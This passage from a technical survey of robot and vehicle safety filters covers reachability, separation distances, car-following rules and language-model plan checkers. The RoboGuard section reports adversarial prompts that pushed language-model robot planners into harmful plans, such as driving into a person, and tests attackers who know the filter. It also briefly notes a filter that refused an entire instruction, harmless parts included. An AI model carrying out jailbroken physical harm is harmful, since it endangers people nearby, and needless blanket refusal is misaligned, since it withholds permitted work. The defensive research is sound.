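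He separates two requirements. First, the sensors must detect each obstacle while the machine can still avoid it. This depends on their range, field of view and update rate, and on the machine's speed. No controller can make up for a failure here, because it cannot act on information it does not have. Second, the machine must be inside the new safe set at the moment of the update. Meeting the first requirement does not ensure the second, because the escape from a new obstacle may lead into an old one, as with two conflicting filters. The filter therefore has to check at each update whether the machine is inside the new safe set, or keep an extra margin beforehand.

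A filter based on a value function must also obtain that function quickly for each new scene. Derajić therefore trains a neural network in advance to estimate how much of the distance to an obstacle the robot's motion will use up. For the braking vehicle, the correct estimate would be the stopping distance. At runtime, the filter measures the distance to the obstacle and subtracts the network's estimate. Because the estimate is by design never negative, the filter can never classify a point inside an observed obstacle as safe, however badly the network is trained. But if the network underestimates the stopping distance, the filter may still accept a state from which a collision is unavoidable.

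A command that is safe now can also be a poor choice when obstacles are moving. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) describes robots that enter a doorway or corridor just before a moving obstacle closes it. Its filter simulates each possible velocity for a short time, using the measured clearance and the tracked speeds of nearby obstacles. In simulation, adding the filter to a standard navigation system raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 53.3 to 96.7 percent and reduced collisions from 46.7 to 3.3 percent.

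For narrower passages, they also developed a planner that samples many possible obstacle movements and avoids commands with very bad outcomes in the worst cases. With the filter, it completed all 60 simulated runs without a collision. Without the filter, it collided in 46.7 percent of runs. Each decision took about half a second, whereas a predictive controller based on barrier functions needed less than 3 milliseconds but collided in 91.7 percent of runs. The results only partly carried over to a public benchmark, where two established planners reached the goal more often.

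### Protective separation around industrial robots

Safety standards for industrial robots include a distance rule, called speed and separation monitoring, that can use live data. It allows a robot to share its workspace with people if the robot always stops before anyone can reach it. The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now includes the method and gives its formulas in a binding annex. The new edition also links the method more explicitly to reliability requirements for the safety equipment.

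The robot has to keep at least the protective separation distance from every person:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person could walk while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the default walking speed as 1.6 metres per second.

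*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to the UR10e, a common robot arm, moving at 5 metres per second. The arm reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 100 milliseconds and 50 millimetres. The resulting distance is 0.236 metres, of which the person's walking accounts for 0.166, without the sensor-dependent terms C and Z_d. This figure is probably too low, because an arm that slowed evenly from 5 metres per second in 100 milliseconds would travel 250 millimetres, not 50. Correcting for this gives 0.44 metres. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for a smaller arm, a UR3 moving at 0.5 metres per second and monitored by a camera system. Slower sensing and greater uncertainty can therefore increase the distance by more than a much lower robot speed reduces it.

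The benefit of live data depends on what the sensors measure. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the usual industrial solution, a light curtain around the workspace that stops the robot when anyone crosses it. If sensors track the person continuously, the robot can resume work as soon as the person is far enough away, and some methods let it continue with a person about 0.2 metres away. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) also uses the measured speeds at which the person and robot approach each other, so the zones where the robot must slow down or stop change size as the two move.

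A filter can turn the rule round and calculate the highest speed that the current distance allows, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If S is the measured distance, v_h the person's speed towards the robot, a the robot's deceleration, T the reaction time and C an allowance for sensor uncertainty, the limit is

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

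Suppose a robot can brake at 5 metres per second squared, reacts in 0.1 seconds and allows 0.1 metres for uncertainty. If a person is half a metre away and the filter assumes they are walking at the default speed, the robot may move towards them at up to 0.51 metres per second. If the tracking system detects that the person is standing still and the filter relies on this, the limit rises to 1.56 metres per second.

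### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for cars

Drivers on a busy road follow one another more closely than they could if they expected the car in front to stop dead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a rule that takes the movement of the car ahead into account. The rule is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The model guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, provided that other drivers stay within reasonable limits. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent the others from hitting it.

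For two cars in the same lane, the rule assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes at up to b_max. The car behind may still accelerate at up to a_acc during its response time ρ, and then has to brake at b_min or more. If the following car's speed is v_r and the lead car's is v_f, the safe distance is

d_min = max { 0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max) }

The first three terms add up to the following car's stopping distance, including its response time. The last term is the stopping distance of the car ahead. If the car ahead is stationary and the response time is 0.1 seconds, the formula gives 14.015 metres for the braking vehicle. This is the same distance at which the predictive filter stopped accepting an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

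The table uses a longer response time of 0.5 seconds. The following car is travelling at 10 metres per second and may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared before it brakes.

| Speed of the car ahead (m/s) | Own minimum braking (m/s²) | Maximum braking of the car ahead (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 14.1 m |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 18.8 m |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 20.4 m |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 19.2 m |
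| 10 | 3 | 6 | 17.1 m |

Once the distance is too short, the rule requires the car to start braking at b_min or more within the response time, and to keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the car ahead, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* adds formal models and theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

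When several cars are nearby, the filter can calculate an acceleration limit for each one and apply the strictest. This works because the rule never requires a car to speed up. If it also required acceleration when another car approached fast from behind, one limit could require speeding up while another required braking, and the filter would have to analyse all the cars together.

The sensors measure the distance and both speeds, but not how hard the car ahead can brake. If the filter assumes unlimited braking, it has to treat every car in front as if it were stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. If it assumes too little braking, the proof no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed braking values, and suggest different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. The last two rows of the table show that rain can increase the safe distance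 by weakening the following car's braking, or reduce it by weakening the braking of the car ahead.

### A safe set that depends on grip and track shape

On a straight road, one braking limit may be enough to describe the surface. In a bend taken near the limit of tyre grip, the safe set also depends on the car's steering and sideways slip, and on the shape of the road ahead. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained a single neural network to estimate the safety value V for many tracks and surfaces, which avoids computing a new function for each one.

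Their model of the car has eight state variables, including its speed, steering angle and distance from the centre line. The car fails if its centre of gravity leaves the track. Besides the car's state, the network receives three inputs that describe the context:

- the left and right edges of the track, sampled every metre over the next 254 metres;
- the friction coefficient, a measure of tyre grip, from 0.4 to 2.0;
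- a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strong a disturbance the car has to withstand.

In each cycle, the filter tests 129 possible commands, including the driver's own. It predicts the state that each one would lead to after a short time Δt and keeps those that satisfy

V(next state) ≥ max { (1 − 3Δt)·V(current state), 0 }

The filter checks commands against the discrete-time barrier condition, with a decay rate of 3 per second. It applies the command closest to the driver's among those that satisfy the condition. If none does, it uses a fallback that was part of the training.

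Sahin and colleagues first simulated the filter with a planner that drove too fast and left the track in every run. The table shows results on 11 tracks not used to train the network. The comparison filter used a network trained only for a grip of 0.92.

| Actual grip | Runs off the track, trained for grip 0.92 only | Runs off the track, grip as an input | Average speed, grip as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
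| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 5.3 m/s |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 8.9 m/s |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 13.1 m/s |
| 1.2 | 43% | 0% | 15.0 m/s |
| 1.6 | 53% | 0% | 16.8 m/s |
| 2.0 | 53% | 0% | 18.9 m/s |

The general network was at most 0.09 metres per second slower than networks trained for the particular track. But each condition had 30 runs, and no failures in 30 runs shows only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Sahin and colleagues also acknowledge that the network is an approximation without a formal guarantee.

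They then deliberately gave the filter the wrong grip value. Errors of up to about 0.1 caused no failures. When the actual grip was 0.92, a value 0.2 too high sent the car off the track in 43 percent of runs, and one 0.2 too low did so in 40 percent. With an error of 0.3 in either direction, the car left the track in about 90 percent of runs. On a slippery surface, overestimates were much worse than underestimates. When the actual grip was 0.72, an assumed value of 0.92 led to failure in 73 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent for an assumed value of 0.52.

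Too high a friction value is dangerous because the filter intervenes too late. More surprisingly, too low a value can also cause failures. In the braking example, extra grip can only help, since full braking stops the vehicle sooner than expected. But the same wheel angle can turn a car more sharply on a surface with more grip, which may explain why steering corrections meant for a slippery road also took the car off the track.

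Sahin and colleagues also installed the filter in a full-size electric car on a closed test area and told a professional driver to try to leave the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 percent of the time while the car was moving, and near the edge it often steered in the direction opposite to the driver's command. The car reached 20.8 metres per second and accelerations of about 1 g. Its centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, but the corridor limit did not cover the sides of the car.

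All these sessions took place on dry pavement with a grip of about 0.92. The engineers also set the filter's grip value to 0.80, 0.85 and 1.00, and the car still stayed inside. They did not try 0.72 or 1.12, the nearest values at which the simulated car had failed. Since they chose the grip value for each run in advance, the experiment doesn't show how the filter would perform with a live estimate.

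### Should context only tighten the limits?

A cautious designer might let sensor data make a filter stricter but never more permissive. Suppose the filter normally assumes the vehicle can brake at 3 metres per second squared, which is low enough for rain. A reading of 2 would make the filter stricter and a reading of 4 would change nothing, so an incorrect "dry road" reading would be harmless. If the filter did accept a reading of 4 on a wet road where the vehicle could brake at only 3, it could let the vehicle come within 12.5 metres of an obstacle at 10 metres per second. The vehicle would then hit the obstacle at 5 metres per second, even under full braking.

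The robot arm carries a similar risk. If it moves at 1.56 metres per second because a person half a metre away seems to be standing still, it needs 0.41 seconds to react and stop. A person who was actually walking towards it would cover 0.66 metres in that time, more than the gap between them. Whenever data loosen a limit, safety depends on the perception system that produced them, so that system needs the same level of assurance as the rest of the filter.

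But a filter that can only become stricter also causes problems. A robot without a map treats all space as occupied until a sensor finds it free, so it could never move if sensor data couldn't relax the filter. It also isn't always clear which value is stricter. The simulated car also left the track when the assumed grip was too low, and assuming that the car ahead can't brake as hard shortens the safe following distance.

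A sensor reading can also tighten the filter too late. The braking vehicle is within its limits at 20 metres if its filter assumes a braking limit of 3 m/s². If a new reading then lowers the limit to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop and no command is safe. The lower limit is correct, but it needed to apply earlier. The designer could avoid this by assuming 2 m/s² from the start, but then the reading would no longer make the filter stricter, and the vehicle would have to drive slowly on dry roads too.

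A more useful test is whether the information will stay true until the machine has stopped. In a static building, free space stays free, so the robot can safely use all of it. A person can move, but only at a limited speed, so the protective separation rule uses their measured position and assumes they may start walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. A filter that also uses the person's measured walking speed needs a limit on how quickly they can speed up.

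Grip is harder to handle in this way because it can change abruptly from one metre of road to the next. The network of Sahin and colleagues treats grip as constant over the 12 seconds for which it assesses safety. A measurement at the wheels describes the road under the vehicle, but the vehicle will brake over the next 12.5 metres. The filter can use this shorter stopping distance only if there is evidence that the road ahead is dry too. Otherwise it has to reserve the 16.7 metres needed on a wet road.

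## How does a filter check plans whose danger depends on what is in the scene?

A filter can put a measured distance or grip value straight into a formula, but other facts about the scene have to become precise rules before the filter can check a plan against them. The right rule depends on what the sensors have found. Driving into a workshop is harmless when it is empty but may be dangerous when someone is kneeling behind the door. Carrying a cup across a desk is a problem only if the cup holds water and there is something on the desk that water would ruin.

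### Stepping a plan through an automaton

Suppose the planner of a mobile robot proposes three actions: go to the corridor, go to the workshop and inspect the drill. The filter turns each action into a proposition, a statement that is either true or false at each step, so the plan becomes goto(corridor), goto(workshop), inspect(drill). Linear temporal logic, a common kind of temporal logic, combines propositions with operators. G means "always", F means "now or at some later step", U means "until", ! means "not" and → means "implies". The rule "never go to the workshop while a person is there" becomes

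G(person(workshop) → !goto(workshop))

The scene map determines whether person(workshop) is true.

Software then converts the rule into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that processes the plan one action at a time. This rule needs two states, "permitted" and "violated". The automaton starts in "permitted" and moves to "violated" if the robot would enter the workshop while the map shows a person there. It then stays in "violated", because no later action can undo the entry. The monitor accepts the plan if the automaton finishes in "permitted".

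| Action | State if the workshop is empty | State if a person is in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | permitted | permitted |
| goto(corridor) | permitted | permitted |
| goto(workshop) | permitted | violated |
| inspect(drill) | permitted | violated |
| Decision | plan passes | plan rejected |

The filter checks a plan against a map of the scene, so its decision may no longer hold if the scene has changed since the map was updated. If someone walks into the workshop after the plan has passed, the filter has to repeat the check before the robot gets there.

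An automaton can also keep track of what the robot has already done, so it can enforce rules about order that a plain list of forbidden actions could not express. The rule "stay out of the workshop until you have been to the front desk" is written !goto(workshop) U goto(desk). Its automaton has an extra state for after the robot has been to the desk, in which the workshop is allowed. A plan passes if it visits the desk and then the workshop, but fails if it visits them in the opposite order. Strictly, the formula also rejects a plan that never visits the desk.

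This memory is useful when harm is spread over several steps. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a household plan that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated steps in between. An automaton could enter a "contaminated" state when the bleach goes in and forbid serving from that cup until someone washes it, but somebody would first have to think of that rule.

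Altaweel and colleagues argue that formal rules are often unavailable and rarely carry over to new settings, so their filter uses none. Instead, a language model judges each action against a description of the scene, and a second language model call updates that description after every step. To test language models as judges, they inserted 91 harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans. When six models judged whole plans in a single pass, at least 90 percent of each model's warnings were correct, but three missed many harmful plans.

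### RoboGuard: a language model writes the rules

RoboGuard keeps the automaton but uses a language model to write its rules. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues designed it for robots whose planner is also a language model (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). In their tests, the planner's training gave it some protection, and it carried out only 1.3 percent of openly harmful commands, but adversarial prompts raised the figure to 92.3 percent. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) also suggests that designers shouldn't rely on the planner's training. It reports that a model's refusals in conversation do not always carry over when the same model controls a robot, although its samples are small and it tried only one wording of each task.

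RoboGuard works in five steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes general rules in plain language and lists the robot's functions, such as goto. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its mapping software updates the scene map, which is a network of regions and objects. Links between regions show where the robot can drive, and links between objects and regions show from where it can reach each object.
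3. A language model receives the rules, the functions and the map. It works through the rules one at a time, reasons about how each applies to the map and writes temporal-logic formulas.
4. Software joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
5. The automaton processes the planner's list of actions, and the plan passes if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

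For example, if the map places a person in the workshop, the model might turn "do not harm anyone" into G(!goto(workshop)). This formula has no proposition for the person, because the model writes new rules when the map changes.

The model that writes the rules never receives the user's instruction, so an adversarial prompt can mislead the planner but cannot directly influence the rules. Both roles used GPT-4o in the tests, so the protection came from giving each copy different inputs, not from using a better model.

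Ravichandran and colleagues describe a filter that follows the proposed plan as far as the safety rules allow, but the algorithm they publish is simpler. It returns the plan unchanged if the plan passes, and otherwise returns only the safety rules. A robot can obey a rule such as G(!goto(workshop)), which means "never go to the workshop", by standing still, so one forbidden step can result in the robot carrying out none of the plan.

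### How many unsafe plans got through

The simulated tests covered seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. Ravichandran and colleagues worded each task in ten ways and tried each version in three types of randomised environment, giving 210 runs for each row of the table.

| Prompts | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans executed with RoboGuard |
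|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful commands | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial prompts prepared without access to the filter | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial prompts, attacker knows the filter's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| The same, and the attacker also knows the scene map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, but with the generated rules instead of the map | – | 3.8% |
| Adversarial prompts, attacker knows all of these | – | 5.2% |

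The robot also completed every safe task with the filter running, so RoboGuard did not achieve these figures by blocking everything. But most of these tasks were simple requests, such as counting chairs or checking whether a door was closed, so they are a weak test for false rejections.

Designers can change the rules to suit the robot's job. A disaster-response robot has to look for victims, so Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. In their disaster test, the share of unsafe plans executed fell from 97.5 to 2.5 percent.

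They also ran the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner. All 35 adversarial prompts led to harmful behaviour without the filter, and none did with it. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks with the filter on. This is good evidence that the filter works outside simulation, but a true failure rate as high as 8 percent could also produce no failures in 35 trials.

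The language model can add rules while the robot is moving. In one of these trials, the robot was prompted to find a person and collide with them. The scene map was empty at first, so the model wrote no rules and the filter let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, the model wrote a rule against driving to that person, and the filter enforced it.

The rule could take effect only after the robot had detected the person and the language model had finished writing. Ravichandran and colleagues report that each check took one query and about 4,300 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. These figures measure computing effort, not delay. A motion-level filter still has to stop the robot in time if someone steps out just in front of it.

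### Obedience to the rules is not correctness of the rules

RoboGuard's theorem says that whatever plan the planner proposes, the filter's output satisfies the generated rules. If the language model has written formulas φ₁ to φₙ, the output satisfies

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The proof works because the plan is finite and each action in it corresponds to exactly one proposition, so the automaton can check the whole plan. The theorem does not guarantee that φ_safe forbids the right things. If the map contains a hammer and the model treats it only as a tool, no formula forbids fetching it for someone who wants to hurt another person, and the automaton will accept the harmful plan because it satisfies φ_safe. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on how well the generated rules match what the designer meant.

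They attribute the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable rules, especially rules about the order of events and rules that depend on subtle meanings, as with the hammer. Another of their tests supports this explanation. In the simulated office building, 4.3 percent of unsafe plans got through. The figure rose to 12.8 percent when the model wrote its formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7 percent when its output was also made more random. The automaton was the same throughout, so the increase came entirely from worse rules.

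Even a sensible-looking formula can have a gap. To stop a robot from blocking a place a, the instructions to RoboGuard's language model suggest

G(goto(a) → F(!goto(a)))

In words, whenever the robot goes to a, it must later do something else. A plan that ends with a drive to the emergency exit correctly fails this rule. But if the robot then answers a question, the plan satisfies the formula taken literally, because answering is a different action from going to the exit. The robot is still in the doorway, and the danger comes from its position, which the formula doesn't describe.

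The failure rate may also vary widely between buildings, which the average doesn't show. The rule-writing model doesn't receive the prompt, so if it misses a hazard on a map once, it may well miss it every time it receives that map.

Long instructions that mix harmless and harmful requests make the rules harder to get right. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, compared RoboGuard with other filters on such instructions and found that RoboGuard's formulas could be incomplete or wrong. In one example, RoboGuard allowed a robot to leave an oven on with its door open. Another filter, SafePlan, refused the whole instruction, including a harmless request to put an oven mitt on the counter.

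Taheri and colleagues think a robot should refuse only the harmful part of an instruction. Their system, RuleGraph, splits the instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest. A language model then checks each plan against plain-language rules, such as never touching a person while holding a knife. The model is not given the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation cannot get a dangerous plan approved. In a test with 97 long instructions that the team wrote, RuleGraph blocked every harmful request, and the robot completed the harmless part in 83.5 percent of cases.

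RuleGraph lacks RoboGuard's guarantee, enforced by an automaton, that a plan cannot break a correct rule. In RuleGraph, ordinary software checks whether each action is physically possible, for example whether the robot has a free hand, but only language models judge whether the plan obeys the safety rules. If they judge wrongly, a plan that breaks a correct rule can pass.

Some commands are too ambiguous to accept or reject, so *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) lets its filter defer the decision.

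### An approved action can hide a forbidden route

A correct rule can still fail to prevent harm if an action's name omits part of what the robot will do. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must reach a safe hall, with a forbidden construction area on the way. The plan contains one action, goto(hall), and the rule is G(!goto(construction)). The automaton receives only goto(hall), so it accepts the plan, and the robot drives through the construction area.

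This problem affects RoboGuard because the planner's goto function finds the most efficient route on its own, so the regions along the way never appear in the plan. The function for inspecting an object also drives the robot to that object.

GARV closes this gap with an action contract, which describes every movement that an action may cause on the map. With the contract, goto(hall) becomes the sequence goto(construction), goto(hall), which the automaton rejects. If the navigation software can choose between several routes, the contract has to include all of them.

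The algorithm tracks the robot's location, the state of the automaton and the action in progress. Starting from the robot's current location, it follows every movement the contract allows and updates the automaton each time. If the automaton reaches "violated", the algorithm records the route as a counterexample. If it tries every possibility without finding a violation, it certifies the plan. The search is small by computing standards. A map with 100 regions, an automaton with two states and a plan of three actions give at most 100 × 2 × 4 = 800 combinations to examine.

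Checking one route is not enough when the robot might take another. In one test case, two routes to the goal were equally short, but only one was safe. A filter that checked only the safe route would pass the plan, even though the navigation software might choose the other. GARV refuses to certify this plan. It can also search for a safe route, but this helps only if the navigation software can be made to follow it.

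Das and colleagues prove that a certified plan obeys the rule on every route in the contract. The proof assumes that the contract includes everything the robot might do and that the automaton represents the rule exactly. An out-of-date map or an undocumented side effect of a function would invalidate the certificate.

In a first test on 28 hand-made cases, the method exposed all 12 hidden hazards, accepted all 14 safe plans and rejected both openly unsafe ones. A second test used 14 cases in which a language model wrote the plan and RoboGuard wrote the rule. RoboGuard's language model correctly forbade the construction area on all four maps, but two plans passed RoboGuard's check even though their routes crossed that area. Two other plans named the area and failed the check, and five safe plans passed.

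In the remaining five cases, the check stopped with an error because the planner and the filter used different formats for the inspect action. Das and colleagues count these cases as neither safe nor unsafe. In a working robot, the designer would have to make sure the filter rejects any plan that causes such an error.

The automaton check took about 0.5 milliseconds for the original plans and 0.7 for the expanded ones, not counting the time to work out the routes. In a separate simulation, Das and colleagues placed a hazard on the shortest route in 30 artificial maps and tried three limits on detour length. GARV found a safe detour in 72 of the 90 combinations and correctly reported that none existed within the limit in the other 18.

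Simply deleting the forbidden region from the map and planning a new route gave the same answers in all 90 combinations. GARV is more useful when the rule depends on the order of events, or when the robot may choose between routes. All of these tests were computer simulations with fixed maps, so they don't show how well the contracts would describe a real robot's movements.

### Keeping a cup of water away from a laptop

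Even an expanded route doesn't specify how an arm moves within a region. A plan filter might approve "take the cup to the sink" even if the arm would carry the cup over an open laptop. An ordinary collision filter would also allow this, because the cup never touches the laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that uses the meaning of objects to restrict the arm's motion.

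The filter first builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 depth-camera images and labels each object. A language model then answers short questions about the object in the robot's hand and each object in the scene. Its answers lead to three kinds of constraint. A spatial constraint forbids a position, such as above a laptop. A behavioural constraint requires the arm to approach certain objects more slowly. A pose constraint requires the robot to keep the held object upright.

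For each spatial constraint, the filter fits a smooth shape around the forbidden space. For "above the laptop", the shape is a column rising from the laptop to beyond the robot's reach. A function g equals 1 on the surface of the shape and is larger outside it, so h = g − 1 can serve as a control barrier function. The usual quadratic program then adjusts the commanded joint speeds to satisfy all the constraints, including ordinary collision limits.

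A simplified example shows how the objects in a scene change the permitted motion. Suppose the column extends 0.2 metres from its centre towards the approaching cup. If the cup is x metres from the centre in that direction, let h = (x/0.2)² − 1, which is 1.25 at 0.3 metres. Brunke and colleagues used the condition ḣ ≥ −h² in one demonstration, which allows the cup to approach at up to 10.4 centimetres per second at that distance. The cautious version, ḣ ≥ −h²/4, allows up to 2.6 centimetres per second. If the robot is holding a dry sponge instead, the column disappears and the arm may cross above the laptop.

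The language model, again GPT-4o, was much better at finding necessary constraints than at leaving out unnecessary ones. When asked about each constraint separately, it found 99 percent of the more than 50 that the researchers had written. But only 60 percent of the constraints it produced were correct, so the filter would sometimes restrict the arm unnecessarily. When asked to list all the constraints at once, it found 78 percent, and 29 percent of those it produced were correct. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the final prompt until the model did well enough on their validation data, so it may do worse on new objects.

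In the robot experiments, a person steered the arm along 40 trajectories while it held various objects. The table shows the average share of time the arm was breaking at least one constraint.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
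| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show that the filter enforced its constraints, but not that the constraints were complete, because the experiment counted only violations of constraints that the filter had generated. If the language model had not mentioned the laptop, a cup above it would not have counted as a violation.

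Barrier function theory guarantees that the robot's hand stays outside the forbidden shapes if it starts outside them and the joints follow the commanded speeds. The guarantee doesn't cover the rule about keeping the cup upright. A strict limit on tilt could have left the quadratic program without a solution, so Brunke and colleagues penalized tilting instead of forbidding it. The median rotation speed was 75 percent lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but the filter could still let the cup tilt if the other constraints required it.

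The filter ran 45 times a second. It also worked with learned planners in a real kitchen, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup into a microwave. In all of these experiments, nothing around the robot moved unless the robot moved it.

### The same punch at a pillar and at a person

A humanoid robot can use nearly identical movements to punch a pillar and to punch a person. In *CSF*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Contextual Safety Filtering on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter allows the punch at the pillar and redirects the punch at the person. The planner is a motion generator, a neural network that turns a sentence such as "throw a forward punch" into a whole-body movement.

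The filter needs no training of its own. For each rule, it asks the motion generator for two reference movements, one that breaks the rule and a harmless alternative. A movement is a long list of numbers, so each reference is a point in a space with many dimensions. The filter measures how far a proposed movement x lies from the safe reference in the direction of the unsafe one:

m(x) = −⟨x − x_safe, x_unsafe − x_safe⟩ / ‖x_unsafe − x_safe‖

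The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The margin m is zero at the safe reference and negative on the unsafe side.

Suppose a movement had only two numbers, with the safe reference at (0, 0) and the unsafe one at (4, 3). A proposed movement at (3, 1) has a margin of −(3·4 + 1·3)/5 = −3. The smallest correction that brings the margin to zero moves it 3 units in the direction from the unsafe reference to the safe one, to (0.6, −0.8). The filter can also pull the movement closer to the safe reference. It repeats these corrections while the generator is still refining the movement.

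The filter activates a rule if the command resembles a forbidden behaviour or if the camera detects someone the rule protects. When neither happens, the filter leaves the movement unchanged. A command to punch a wall can therefore pass in an empty room but activate a rule when a person is present.

Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable correction always exists, that a non-negative margin stays non-negative, and that each correction reduces any violation by at least a chosen fraction. The margin formula doesn't include the distance to the person, so a movement with a non-negative margin could still hit someone standing close by. The proof also assumes an exact solution, while the deployed software uses an approximation that leaves a small part of each violation uncorrected.

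Yang and colleagues tested the filter on 2,688 short movements produced by four motion generators. They counted a danger event when a hand or foot moved fast and far from the body for long enough to exceed a threshold set from harmless movements. The filter reduced the rate of these events by 90 percent for three generators and by 80 percent for the fourth. Between 88 and 100 percent of harmless movements stayed essentially the same or moved closer to the safe alternative.

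The filter also activated the right rules in every unsafe case. But in these simulated tests, the researchers told the filter which people and objects were present, so the tests didn't measure the effect of camera errors.

On the real robot, the filter redirected a punch when the command named a person and when the command named a pillar but a person was standing there. It allowed the punch when only the pillar was present. In another trial, a person came into view after the robot had begun to punch at an object. The filter replaced the rest of the movement, so the robot never completed the punch. Yang and colleagues show these trials as individual demonstrations and give no success rate.

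The correction changes the robot's posture, but the generator still determines its walking path. A robot that no longer punches may therefore still walk towards the person, and a collision filter would have to stop it.

### One learned filter for many instructions

Each of these filters turns a rule into something a person can inspect, such as a formula, a shape or a pair of movements. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) asked whether a neural network could learn to follow an instruction such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle" directly. A larger pretrained network turns the camera images, the instruction and the position of the robot's arm into a numerical summary. The filter is called "latent" because it works with this summary.

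A second network estimates the safety value of each proposed action from this summary. It is a learned version of the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but its values change with the instruction. The action passes if its estimated value is above a small positive threshold. Otherwise, the filter samples other actions and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the planner's action.

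Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on 50 scenes per task. One version received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, while the other relied on camera images.

| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: runs completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
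| Wiping a table: runs with a forbidden collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |

The filter responds to the instruction. In the block-moving scenes, when the planner steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched it in 26 percent of runs if the instruction named that object as an obstacle and in 74 percent if the instruction did not mention it. With objects that had not appeared in training, these figures were 52 and 60 percent, so the instruction made much less difference. The filter still allows collisions in nearly half of all runs, so it is far from ready for use around people, and Tabbara and colleagues do not claim any guarantee.

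Training such a filter also requires a way to label failures. In these experiments, the simulator supplied the exact distance to each obstacle. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, might label failures that are hard to measure, such as a spilled drink. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these models on 250 images in which the robot had disturbed a protected object and 250 in which it had not. The table shows three of the models.

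| Model | Failures detected | Harmless images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy but missed more than four in ten failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected far more, but only because it also reported a failure in nearly two thirds of the harmless images. Two other models labelled every image harmless. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that these models may help label training data but are not yet reliable enough to define a filter's failure set. The test was also easier than a filter's task, because the models only had to recognise damage that had already happened, while a filter has to prevent damage.

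### What each filter proves and what it only measures

Every proof for these systems starts after a person or a program has translated the meaning of a scene into mathematics. Experiments are needed to test how good that translation is.

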